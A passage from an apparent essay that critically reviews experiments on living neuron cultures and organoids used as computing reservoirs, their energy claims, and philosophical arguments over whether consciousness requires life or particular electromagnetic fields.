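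Living reservoirs also vary a great deal in accuracy. In *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing* (2022), cultures grown in patterned networks had to distinguish two digits spoken by one woman. Their accuracy averaged 82.5%, but individual networks ranged from 17% to 100%. Networks with clearly separate clusters did best, and five of the six most clustered scored 100%. Average accuracy fell to 64.1% when the speaker changed, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

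### Living and artificial reservoirs on the same patterns

*Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues, 2026) compared a living reservoir directly with an artificial one. The group, in Pisa, grew mouse neurons on an array of 4,096 electrodes and delivered simple images as patterns of pulses, using electrodes as pixels. They waited 10 seconds between patterns so that the culture could return to its usual activity. Their readout used the spike count at each electrode, except those in a square around the stimulated ones.

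The artificial reservoir had 4,096 simulated units with fixed random connections. The team added noise to its input and based that noise on the spontaneous activity of the real cultures.

| Task | Living culture | Artificial reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Four single points | 98% | 82% |
| Bars at four angles | 92% | 98% |
| Ten digits shaped as on a digital clock | About 71% | Similar |
| Handwritten digits | About 35% | Similar on several digits |

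The culture's better performance on single points is probably an artifact of the design. Ciampi and colleagues attribute it to the added noise, which disrupts the signal more when it is all at one spot. They treat the artificial reservoir's performance on the other tasks as a rough upper limit.

The study didn't test a readout connected directly to the input. For the clock digits, a weighted sum of the input pulses could identify every digit perfectly, because there were only ten patterns and each was the same every time. The score of 71% therefore measures how much of the pattern survived its passage through the culture, and isn't evidence that the culture made the problem easier. The handwritten digits varied more. The team used 200 images at reduced resolution, and electrodes pulsed at random, with darker pixels more likely to trigger a pulse. A direct readout might have made mistakes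 on these images, so its score would have been a useful comparison.

The timing of the useful activity also makes it unclear what the culture contributed. For the clock digits, accuracy was highest when the readout used only the first 5 milliseconds after the pulses, and it fell as the team extended that window. Five milliseconds is about enough for a signal to cross one synapse. The later activity, as signals circulate through the network, would normally give a reservoir its memory, but here it mostly made the patterns harder to tell apart.

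Electrical traces of the stimulation are also strongest in those first milliseconds. The team removed signals that were too large or too wide to be spikes, but some traces may have remained. These probably don't explain the whole result. When a readout trained on the first day had to classify clock digits on later days, its accuracy fell to 46% on the second day and 37% on the third, compared with 12% for guessing. Accuracy would probably have fallen less if the readout had relied only on leftover traces, because the pulses were identical each day. Retraining the readout daily kept accuracy near 70%, so the cultures still responded differently to different digits, but their responses changed from day to day.

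### Slowing the drift with light

In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois tried to keep a readout accurate for longer. They used motor neurons grown from mouse stem cells and modified to respond to blue light. They delivered the input as pulses of light, which avoids most of the electrical interference that complicates other experiments, and recorded the response with 128 electrodes. Each of the ten input patterns lasted one second, with one flash in pattern 1, two in pattern 2, and so on up to ten.

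The team sorted the cultures into four types by their spontaneous activity, then trained a readout for an hour on 3,600 patterns and tested it unchanged for 12 hours. The best type fired in bursts about once a second, with scattered single spikes in between. These cultures averaged about 80% accuracy early on, and the best individual cultures came close to 95%. Cultures that burst only every 10 seconds or so did worse, probably because their long bursts obscured the responses to one-second patterns. After about two hours, accuracy fell in every type.

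To slow this decline, Kim and colleagues added a faint background light that brightened and dimmed once a second, at a tenth of the intensity of the input. They borrowed the idea from chaos control, a branch of physics that uses small, well-timed nudges to keep an irregular system regular. The light synchronized the bursts with the patterns, so the culture was in a similar condition each time a pattern arrived. Readouts stayed above 60% accuracy for about six hours, up to 3.5 times as long as without the light. Five hours after training, accuracy was about 2.5 times as high as without it. After six hours, the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes.

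The baseline was standard reservoir computing without the background light. This comparison fairly tests whether the light helps, and the gain is large. It doesn't test whether the neurons are useful for the task, because a light sensor and a counter could identify every pattern from the number of flashes.

Kim and colleagues also moved a trained readout from one culture to another, which they call "knowledge transplant". They recorded both cultures' responses, calculated a transformation that aligned the new culture's activity with the old one's, and adjusted the readout to match. Within about 10 minutes, the new culture with the adjusted readout outperformed the best result from training a readout from scratch. The transplant moves the readout's weights and doesn't change the new culture's cells, so any knowledge it transfers was already in the software. This is useful for a commercial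 device because the weights can be kept after the tissue dies.

### Braille with three organoids

*Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025), a University of Bristol study, provides the clearest baseline. The researchers slid a touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, for 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. Four features of the touch in each region set the number, strength, duration and delay of the electrical pulses from its electrode, so 32 numbers described each stimulus. A classifier identified the letter from the spikes at each electrode during the following half second, excluding the first 10 milliseconds.

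The classifier averaged 61% with a single organoid and reached 83% with the combined responses of three. When Liu and colleagues gave the 32 numbers directly to the same kind of classifier, it scored 82%. A single organoid therefore lost much of the information in the stimulus, while three together preserved about as much as the classifier could use when given the numbers directly.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids' real contribution is resistance to noise, and their figures look persuasive at first:

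| Disturbance | Three organoids | Stimulus without organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 55% |
| Uniform noise | 82% | 67% |
| Missing values | 72% | 59% |
| Extreme values | 68% | 65% |

But the researchers added the disturbances to the organoids' spike counts after the organoids had responded. The tissue never received a noisy stimulus, so it could not have filtered out the noise. Repetition is a simpler explanation, because three organoids responded to the same stimulus and information lost at one electrode was often available at another. In the baseline, each of the 32 numbers appeared only once. To test for filtering, the researchers could disturb the pulses before sending them to the organoids. They could also give the software-only classifier several separately disturbed copies of the stimulus to measure how much repetition alone helps.

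None of these studies shows that tissue can do anything on these tasks that ordinary software can't. They also read the tissue's output from its spikes, so they don't show whether its electric field contributed.

### FinalSpark's organoids and Cortical Labs' CL1

Liu and colleagues ran the Braille experiment from Bristol on organoids kept by FinalSpark. The company's Neuroplatform lets researchers use Python programs to stimulate and record from organoids over the internet. The system has four electrode arrays, each holding up to four organoids. Each organoid has eight electrodes spaced 200 micrometres apart. The organoids contain neurons and two kinds of supporting cell, astrocytes and oligodendrocytes. They sit where liquid meets air, and a continuous flow of growth medium feeds them.

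The organoids' average lifetime may be shorter than the 100 days that Scientific American reported. Liu and colleagues treat 100 days as roughly the maximum under good conditions, and the survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of two to twelve weeks. Organoids have no blood vessels, so cells far from the surface eventually run short of oxygen and die.

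The CL1 is the commercial successor to DishBrain and the device used for the Doom demonstration. It holds human neurons on an array of 59 electrodes, compared with DishBrain's 1,024 recording sites. It has a built-in life-support system, so customers don't need a separate incubator, but someone still has to grow the neurons and replace them when they die. Schottlender and colleagues say the cells can last up to six months. Customers can buy a unit or use one remotely through the Cortical Cloud.

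The number of neurons in a unit is unclear. It is 200,000 in some accounts, 800,000 in others, and about 8 million in the table in Schottlender and colleagues' survey. The number may depend on how many cells a laboratory puts on the chip and how many survive, but with a fortyfold range, calculations of efficiency per neuron don't mean much.

By August 2026 there was a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore. The claimed power use is 25 watts per unit and 800–1,000 watts per rack, but 20 units at 25 watts each would use only 500 watts. The rack figure may include shared equipment or refer to a rack with more units. In their survey, Schottlender and colleagues list the CL1's power as "less than" about 1 kilowatt, possibly because they applied a figure for a whole rack to one unit.

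### Energy use and useful work

The familiar comparison between the human brain and the Frontier supercomputer is a poor guide to the efficiency of a CL1. Talavera and Ulmann estimate that the brain is between a thousand and a million times more efficient, which is a wide range, and a culture in a dish does far less than a brain.

The CL1 uses far more power per neuron than a human brain does. A brain with 86 billion neurons running on 20 watts uses about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. A CL1 with 800,000 neurons running on 25 watts uses about 31 millionths of a watt per neuron, more than 100,000 times as much. With 8 million neurons, the ratio would still be over 10,000. The cells themselves presumably don't use much more power than cells in a brain, so nearly all of the CL1's power must go to pumps, heating and electronics. This equipment would need to support far more neurons before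 the efficiency of the cells made much difference.

Watts alone can't settle whether a device is efficient, because they measure how fast it uses energy and not what it accomplishes. A useful measure is the energy for each correct answer:

E = P × t / n

where P is the power, t the time and n the number of correct answers in that time. A device that uses 25 watts and one that uses 1,000 watts are equally efficient if the second gives correct answers 40 times as fast.

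None of the experiments described above used a CL1, but they give a rough idea of how fast living reservoirs work. The Illinois cultures received one pattern a second during testing, and the Pisa cultures received one every ten seconds. At those rates, a 25-watt unit would use 25 or 250 joules per pattern, before counting any errors. By comparison, a linear classifier that scores 26 letters from the 32 numbers in the Braille experiment needs 832 multiplications. An ordinary processor can do those in about a microsecond, which even at 25 watts would use only 25 millionths of a joule.

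This comparison puts the tissue at a disadvantage because the tasks are so small that life support accounts for most of the energy used. A larger culture that handled many inputs at once might be much more efficient with the same pumps and heaters. But that is a prediction about a future device, and the claimed 25 watts isn't evidence for it.

A proper benchmark would give a biohybrid system and a digital one the same task, require the same accuracy, and count all the energy each uses. For the biohybrid system, that should include the energy for life support, the electronics that stimulate and record, the computer that runs the readout, growing replacement cells every few months, and retraining the readout as the tissue drifts. For the digital system, it should include the energy used in training. Schottlender and colleagues describe the lack of agreed benchmarking methods as one of the field's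 basic limitations and propose a common framework. Until someone compares the two kinds of system on the same task, the CL1's low power use isn't evidence that it computes efficiently.

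## The case that only living tissue will do

How efficiently living neurons compute has little bearing on whether they could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues for biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. If he is right, living neurons on a chip meet a necessary condition for consciousness that no digital computer meets.

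Few defenders of biological naturalism say outright that only living tissue can be conscious. They disagree about which property of life matters, and several of them would accept that an artificial device with that property could be conscious.

### Searle's causal powers

The name "biological naturalism" comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, by Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, retells his thought experiment, in which he sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese characters with others. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He thought putting the computer inside a robot wouldn't help, because the robot's camera would only supply more symbols.

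Searle thought that machines could think, since brains are machines. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes a 1980 passage in which he limits thought to brains and machines "with internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". He held that a program simulating a brain lacks those powers, just as a program simulating a storm describes water but cannot make anyone wet.

This argument excludes programs but not non-living devices. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but a flask of acid and enzymes can digest meat without being alive. Searle's condition also leaves open which powers of the brain matter, and later writers have tried to identify them.

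### Self-production, metabolism and fields

Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's activity in its environment, emphasize autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its boundary with its surroundings. A cell does this, but a car factory does not, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, attributes the claim that self-production implies consciousness to the philosopher Evan Thompson. Taken literally, this claim makes life sufficient for consciousness, so every bacterium and every neuron in a culture would be conscious. Seth claims only that life is necessary for consciousness.

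The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reached a related view by criticising a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs. The person behaves as before, and it seems odd that experience should disappear while behaviour stays the same, so silicon apparently supports experience too. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith denies that silicon parts could match neurons so closely. Metabolic limits, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all influence neural activity, so the silicon brain would work differently inside and eventually behave differently. There would then be no reason to assume that its experience stayed the same.

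Seth adds two examples. The first is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. The philosopher Rosa Cao uses this example to argue that brain functions are tied to their chemistry. The second comes from Chintaluri and Vogels, whose work suggests that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Such spikes would both signal to other cells and help maintain the neuron.

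Seth's own case starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Predictions about the outside world help a person find out what is there, while predictions about blood pressure or temperature mainly help keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad. He then uses the free energy principle, the theory behind DishBrain's feedback, to extend the idea to single cells, which also have to maintain themselves. He suggests that minimising free energy in metabolism and in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same thing, though he acknowledges that this is disputed.

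Seth distinguishes a weak version of biological naturalism from a strong one. In the weak version, consciousness depends on functions such as field effects, continuous change and precise timing, and perhaps only living systems can perform them. In the strong version, consciousness depends partly on metabolism and self-production, so a conscious machine would have to be alive. Seth leans towards the strong version. Since he groups field theories of consciousness with the weak version, the field gap is not his main reason for doubting that computers could be conscious.

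Mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, maintain a strong electric field across their membranes in the process. According to Seth, the biochemist Nick Lane proposes that such fields may influence synapses and neuronal firing, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate them. If Lane is right, a cell must respire to produce the relevant field. Seth offers the proposal as an intriguing hint and doesn't rest his case on it.

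### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree with Seth that the brain's material matters, but they still describe what it does as computation. They summarise their theory, biological computationalism, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). It attributes three properties to computation in the brain:

- It is hybrid. Discrete events such as spikes affect continuous processes such as voltages, chemical gradients and fields, which in turn affect the spikes.
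- It is scale-inseparable. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain influence one another, and no clean line separates the algorithm from the material that carries it out.
- It is metabolically grounded. The limited energy supply shapes what the brain can represent and how it learns.

Milinkovic and Aru give ephaptic coupling as one example of a continuous process that influences spikes. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* describes another, in which the enzyme protein kinase A gradually accumulates evidence about the activity of connected neurons until it triggers an abrupt change in the network. Milinkovic and Aru say that in the brain "the substrate is the algorithm", whereas a program in a conventional computer doesn't alter the transistors that run it.

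They also say that theirs is not a "biology or nothing" argument. A new kind of hardware could qualify if it had the same tight coupling between levels and worked under real energy limits. The views therefore differ on both machines and dishes:

| View | What matters | A non-living machine | Neurons in a dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's causal powers | Possible, with equivalent powers | Depends on which powers count |
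| Thompson | Self-production | Doubtful unless it produces itself | Each living cell qualifies |
| Godfrey-Smith | Inner workings shaped by metabolism, fields and timing | Silicon parts would not work the same way | Cells have these features, without a brain's organisation |
| Seth | Probably life itself | It would have to be alive, but not carbon-based | A test case |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Hybrid, scale-inseparable, energy-limited computation | Possible with new hardware | Has components of the right kind |

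The entries in the last column are mostly inferences from each view, but Seth discusses organoids directly. He thinks a body and an environment are probably very important for consciousness, but he finds it conceivable that consciousness is biological and needs neither. Organoids are a test case because they are alive and typically lack both.

### The argument in three premises

A strict argument for living tissue needs more than any one of these authors claims. Its strongest form combines them:

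1. Experience depends on a process in which spikes, electric fields, chemistry and energy use continually affect one another.
2. Taking one part out of this process, or copying only its pattern, loses something that experience depends on.
3. Only living tissue can have the whole process.

It follows that only living tissue can have experience, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

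**Experience depends on the whole process.** The brain works this way to some extent, but that doesn't show that every part of the process matters for experience. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes this objection to Milinkovic and Aru. They connect their three properties with the unity and coherence of experience, but they haven't fully established that the properties constitute consciousness rather than just accompany it in animals. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a blog post on their paper, accepts the first two properties but suggests that metabolism is incidental.

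Experiments can't easily settle the matter. Cutting off the brain's blood supply ends consciousness within seconds, but it also disrupts the spikes, so a functionalist expects the same result. A better experiment would change the chemistry or the field, keep every spike the same, and ask whether the person's experience changed. But the person would answer by moving muscles, which spikes control, so the answer would be the same whether or not the experience had changed. The second premise also implies that nobody could change the chemistry or the field while keeping every spike the same.

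Seth answers that a theory can gain support by explaining features of experience, as in his account of why emotions feel good or bad. But that account relies on regulation, and Seth allows that a robot could really regulate its energy and repair needs without being autopoietic, or self-producing. He would have to show that self-production explains something about experience that regulation doesn't.

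**The parts can't be separated without loss.** Seth describes a way to make part of this claim measurable. Let Y be a large-scale description of a system, such as a list of which neurons are firing, and let X be everything at a finer scale. The large-scale description is informationally closed if

P(Y(t+1) | Y(t), X(t)) = P(Y(t+1) | Y(t))

The condition is met when knowing the fine details doesn't improve a prediction made from the large-scale description alone. A properly working computer meets it by design, because measuring the transistors adds nothing to a prediction made from the state of the program. If fields or nitric oxide help determine the next spikes, a list of current spikes fails the condition. Seth presents such measures as a way to find out how far brains can be described without their finer details, and the answer could differ between brain regions and timescales.

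If closure fails, a model using only spikes leaves something out, but another model might still include it. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, argues that ephaptic coupling puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to leave such processes out, and that a simulation with enough detail could take longer than the age of the universe. Mitchell Porter replies in a comment that the extra processes only require a finer-grained simulation. Parra answers that if consciousness is a substrate, a simulation that leaves out finer levels is by definition not that substrate, and so not conscious. A functionalist would deny that consciousness is a substrate.

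The essay's point about running time is a practical objection, and Chirimuuta develops a more careful one in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. She calls a system practically medium independent if a description of it is rich enough to account for its behaviour and engineers could feasibly implement that description in a very different material. She argues that brains don't meet this standard, because separating a computation from its material takes a lot of resources and evolution had more economical solutions that exploited the particular chemistry of cells. She concludes that brain-like performance probably needs living neurons, unless someone makes a breakthrough in inorganic computing. But she is writing about cognition, and a system that is impractical to build could still be capable of experience.

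Even a perfect copy of the brain's causal organisation would not end the dispute. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) cites the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between a role and its realiser, the material that plays the role. People's own experience comes with both, so they can't tell by introspection which one is crucial.

**Only living tissue can have the whole process.** This premise is the weakest of the three, because some non-living devices already have functions that depend closely on their material. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Seth recounts that some of the resulting circuits relied on how close their components were to the power supply, while others worked only at certain room temperatures. Thompson tried to fix the temperature problem by evolving circuits in fridges. The same configuration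 might not have worked the same way on another chip. The response of the Pong-playing hydrogel also depends on its material, specifically on how ions move through it and on its history.

Neither device has a metabolism, so neither has everything the first premise lists, but they do show that inseparability from a material isn't unique to life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues more generally that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. One of Seth's links between inference and metabolism, for example, is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This limit applies to laptops as well as neurons.

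Self-production is the best candidate for something that machines lack. But Seth rejects the idea that life must be carbon-based. If someone built a non-carbon system that made and repaired its own parts, he would count it as living in the relevant sense. The third premise would then be true almost by definition, but "living tissue" would no longer mean cells.

### From the only known case to the only possible case

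Seth observes that every known conscious system is biological and alive. The step from there to "only living systems can be conscious" looks like ordinary induction, but the observation favours the conclusion less than it seems to. Bayes' rule shows why. Let L be the hypothesis that consciousness requires life, N the hypothesis that it doesn't, and E the observation that every known case is alive. Then

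P(L | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | L) / P(E | N)] × [P(L) / P(N)]

The observation changes the odds only if it is more likely under L than under N. It is certain under L, but it is also very likely under N, because until recently evolution was the only process that produced anything as complicated as a brain, and evolution works with cells. We also have no accepted test that could add a machine to the list of known cases. The ratio in brackets is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change. Similarly, two centuries ago everything with wings that could fly under its own power was alive, but that was no reason to think that flight required metabolism.

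A defender might reply that none of today's capable computers is known to be conscious, but that counts against N only if they aren't conscious, which is the point in dispute.

Seth says the observation suggests that biological naturalism is no more speculative than the view that computation suffices for consciousness. In an essay quoted in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, he calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation". That is a reason to take cells in a dish more seriously than a program with similar abilities, but it doesn't establish that a non-living device can't be conscious.

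### Does a dish meet the requirement?

Suppose the argument succeeds. Whether neurons in a dish then qualify depends on what has to be alive.

If the requirement is cellular metabolism, cultured neurons meet it. Each neuron replaces worn-out proteins, maintains its own membrane and powers its ion pumps, which account for most of its energy use, according to Bishop and Nasuto. They also describe a slower link between metabolism and firing. ATP that leaves the cell breaks down into adenosine, which mostly inhibits neurons, so past activity affects later firing. Both processes can occur in a dish, although growth medium may dilute the adenosine. A culture also has spikes, chemistry and at least weak electric fields, so all the parts of the first premise are present.

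If the requirement is instead self-maintenance by an organism, neurons in a dish don't meet it, because people and machines keep them alive. A flat culture's outer boundary is the plastic well. Most mature neurons can't divide, so the culture can't replace the cells it loses. An organoid builds more of its own structure, but it usually lacks blood vessels. Neither has a heartbeat, a gut or hormones to regulate, so neither has the bodily states that the predictions in Seth's theory are about.

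A culture can therefore consist of hundreds of thousands of self-maintaining cells without being a self-maintaining whole. In the DishBrain experiment, a culture that missed the ball received random pulses, but its supply of nutrients stayed the same. Nothing in the game affected whether the cells lived, whereas an animal that repeatedly fails to catch its prey starves.

Bishop and Nasuto think the organism is what counts. Nasuto had helped build a robot steered by cultured rat neurons. Its sensors sent signals to the culture, and the culture's activity drove its wheels. Nasuto and colleagues concluded that such robots, as currently engineered, don't escape Searle's argument. Bishop and Nasuto later said that the robot showed no evidence of agency or understanding, which they blamed on the missing "whole-system metabolic organisation". But the robot's simple behaviour doesn't prove that this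 was the cause. A small, unstructured network might show no agency even if metabolism in a dish were enough, and a lack of evidence for experience isn't evidence that the cells had none. Bishop and Nasuto's conclusion depends on their theory that things matter to a system only if it has to keep itself in existence.

### What a defender of the dish can say

Dependence on machines doesn't by itself rule out consciousness. A patient in intensive care may need a ventilator, a dialysis machine and a feeding tube and still be awake and in pain. Equipment helps supply that patient's brain cells with oxygen and nutrients, much as it does for cultured neurons. Someone who denies that cultured neurons are conscious therefore has to point to something else the patient has and they lack. The obvious candidate is a body that the brain still senses and partly regulates. Another is that the patient's brain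 developed in a body and learned to predict its states, while an organoid has never had a body.

A defender can also settle for the cellular requirement, but kidney cells and yeast have a metabolism too. To avoid counting them as conscious, the defender has to add a further condition, such as a certain kind of neural organisation or a strong enough field. Seth faces the same problem, since he denies that all life is conscious and leaves open what separates conscious living systems from the rest. If the further condition mostly explains which living systems are conscious, it becomes harder to say why a non-living device that met it should be ruled out.

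Engineers could also try to give a culture a stake in what it does by tying its glucose supply to its performance, so that cells that lost the game would run short of energy. The culture's activity would then help determine whether it survived, which would put it closer to an animal's situation than receiving random pulses does. Seth would probably not be satisfied, because he notes that the goals of living things usually come from within, and here engineers would choose the goal and could switch the arrangement off. But if a stake in survival is what matters, it isn't obvious that its origin should make a difference. An experiment designed to starve cells when they fail would make the question of their moral status especially pressing.

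## The case that a non-living device could produce the right field

Most field theories of consciousness don't require life. An electric field of strength E pushes on a charge q with the force F = qE, whether a neuron or a wire produced the field. If experience depends on the brain's field, any device that produces the right field should have experience too.

The field view still rules out conventional digital computers, according to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which compares what different theories imply about AI. But it usually allows complex consciousness in artificial systems whose local fields join up and still carry distinct information. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that this might require hardware designed to generate and exploit such fields. Nick Lane's proposal about mitochondria is an exception among field views because it ties the relevant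 field to respiration.

### McFadden's theory

People can ride a bicycle and whistle a tune without attending to either, but they can't do long division while holding a conversation. McFadden, of the University of Surrey, explains this with his conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, which holds that the brain processes information in two ways. In this theory, the network of neurons does many things in parallel without consciousness, while the activity of the brain's electromagnetic field is conscious thought, which handles one thing at a time because there is only one field.

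The process begins when neurons fire together. Suppose N neurons each contribute a field of strength a at some point. The total is Na if their contributions peak at the same moment, but only about √N × a if the timing is random, because most of them then cancel. By this estimate, 10,000 neurons firing in step produce a field about 100 times as strong as the same neurons firing at random. McFadden regards synchronous firing as the most reliable sign of conscious perception. He thinks this is because information becomes conscious when the neurons that encode it fire together and add it to the field.

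The contributions then combine. At each point in the brain, the total field is the sum

E = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + …

where each term is the field from one source. A neuron that responds to red and a neuron that responds to middle C can therefore both affect the field, even though they are in different parts of the cortex. McFadden describes the result as an analogue computation, in which new signals reinforce or cancel one another and the field already present.

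Finally, the combined field affects some neurons that are already close to their threshold. McFadden suggests that voltage-sensitive channels, including HCN2, make neurons responsive to it. The change in their firing leads to speech and movement, which is how people can report what they are conscious of. He thinks both systems arose as brains became more densely packed, with natural selection protecting circuits from stray fields where the fields did harm and making circuits more sensitive where the fields helped.

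The field probably does less of the computing than this description suggests. Fields in the brain add up, and addition alone can't compute much, which is why the three-cell reservoir described earlier needed a cell with a threshold. In McFadden's loop, the thresholds are in the neurons. The field may carry information between them, but anything beyond addition happens where the field acts on a neuron's membrane. A device would therefore need components that respond to the field as well as components that produce it.

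In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), McFadden makes a prediction, untested at the time, about the P300, an electrical wave that accompanies decisions about a stimulus. He expects suitably shaped radio or microwave fields to strengthen or block the movement that normally goes with this wave, depending on the fields' frequency and phase.

### A computer that lets the fields in

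McFadden proposes a computer that makes use of the stray fields that chip designers try to suppress. His 2025 design, which he calls "very sketchy", has three layers:

- A logic layer of digital circuits, which generate fields as they work.
- A field layer, in which waves from synchronized components interfere.
- An interaction layer, which detects the combined field and adjusts the logic gates.

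He suggests reprogrammable chips for the first layer, antennas and waveguides for the second, and field-sensitive transistors for the third. His proposed machine contains no living cells.

Nobody has built this computer. McFadden acknowledges that outside signals could disrupt it, that no established method exists for training a field, and that the computer might need a body to reason as people do.

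McFadden cites one of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits as a possible precedent. By his account, 5,000 generations of selection produced a chip that could distinguish two tones. Some of its components had no wired connection to the input or output, but the chip worked less well without them. He reports that Thompson's group suspected coupling through electromagnetic fields. However, the components may have been connected through the power supply, which influenced some of Thompson's circuits.

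McFadden's choice of hardware also raises the question of which field is right. An electromagnetic wave's length is its speed divided by its frequency. At 40 cycles a second, a common brain rhythm, a wave in empty space is 7,500 kilometres long. Even in brain tissue it is hundreds of metres long, far too long to form an interference pattern inside a head. The brain's field varies from place to place mainly because its sources are in different places.

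Waveguides and resonators work with waves of roughly their own size. In a device that fits on a desk, those waves would oscillate billions of times a second. McFadden's computer would therefore use a different kind of field from the brain's. That may not matter if consciousness only requires a field that combines information, but if it requires a field like the brain's, the machine would not have one.

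### Hales's inorganic membrane

Colin Hales, of the University of Melbourne, wants to reproduce the brain's own kind of field. In *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a chip that would be "a form of inorganic artificial brain tissue". Unlike his chip, a neuromorphic chip implements a mathematical model of how neurons signal. Its voltages can represent those of a neuron, but its circuits don't reproduce the field around a neuron's membrane.

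Hales's chip would use inorganic parts to produce slowly changing electric and magnetic fields like those of neural tissue, and those fields would affect how the chip worked. It would not use a model of the brain. He expects a large enough version to produce signals like those in an EEG, a recording of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp.

In the brain, these fields start at the ion channels. Hales tells Hunt in *Can computers ever be conscious?* that the sources are about 5 nanometres across and number in the trillions. Their fields have directions as well as strengths, so a copy would also need the right arrangement of sources.

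Hales has described building something much simpler than a chip. In *Neuromorphic Chips*, a mailing-list post, Hales (2022) reported work on a model of one patch of membrane, more than 50,000 times life size, with a single "ion channel" in the middle. He was calibrating the equipment that positions its sensor and expected to settle the argument by the end of that year. He doesn't appear to have published any results from the model.

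Enlarging a membrane also changes its field. The average field across a membrane is E = V/d, where V is the voltage across it and d is its thickness. With 70 mV across 5 nanometres, the field is 14 million V/m. In a copy 50,000 times as thick, a quarter of a millimetre, the same voltage would give a field of only 280 V/m. Restoring the original strength would take 3,500 volts. The enlarged copy can keep the shape of the field, but not both the voltage and the field strength. Someone who thinks experience depends on the field has to decide which of these properties matters.

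Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, compare such a chip to a flying aircraft because it would be a real case of the phenomenon, not a calculation of one. But they concede that nobody can explain how electromagnetic fields produce experience. So Hales could copy the field and still not know whether the chip was conscious.

### How field theories differ over hardware

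Hunt and Jones (2023), in *Fields or firings?*, favour general resonance theory, which holds that all matter has some capacity for experience, though usually an extremely rudimentary one. On this theory, experience resides mainly in electromagnetic fields. When fields resonate, more information passes between them, and simple experiences combine into complex ones. The simple experiences persist, so a brain contains many conscious entities, with one dominant at any moment. Hunt and Jones conclude that an artificial brain would have a mind if it replicated the fields of an organic one, though no such brain exists.

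Other field theories set different requirements. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, found 21 field theories and scored how fully each answered seven questions, including what the minimum condition for experience is and where one experience ends. Scores ran from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that experiments had validated the answer. No answer scored 5, and only one scored 4. The researchers examined three of the more developed theories in detail.

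| Theory | What produces a simple experience | What combines experiences | Where it might appear in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational architectonics | A local field that a group of neurons sustains for about 0.1 to 0.9 seconds | Local fields that start and stop together | Analogue neurons and networks of oscillators |
| CEMI | A field that encodes complex information | Synchronous firing | Wave-based computers, neuromorphic chips and McFadden's hybrid |
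| Zero-point field theory | Matter that resonates with the electromagnetic field in its lowest-energy state | Quantum systems that share a stable state | Experiments with ultracold atoms or with light strongly coupled to matter |

All three theories allow consciousness in non-living systems but rule out complex consciousness in modern digital computers. A device that satisfies one theory might not satisfy another. For example, a network of electronic oscillators could have the local fields that operational architectonics requires without the quantum states that zero-point field theory requires. For anything beyond very simple experiences, the zero-point theory might also require artificial counterparts of neurotransmitters and of the brain's microcolumns (small columns of cortical neurons). Such a device would copy the brain more closely than the one McFadden has in mind, but it still wouldn't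 have to be alive.

### Does a unified field explain unified experience?

The main argument for field theories is that experience is unified. Someone looking at a red apple sees its colour and shape together, although separate circuits in the brain process them. The binding problem is the question of how the colour and shape come together.

Hunt and Jones argue that neurons alone don't explain how the brain binds colour and shape. The circuits for each have few direct links and don't meet in any central visual area, and the brain can't have a separate detector for every possible scene. Synchronous firing doesn't always accompany binding, and it also occurs under anaesthesia. Yet the separate circuits together produce one continuous field. Strupp (2024), in *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, makes the stronger claim that experience can arise only through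 real physical integration within such a field.

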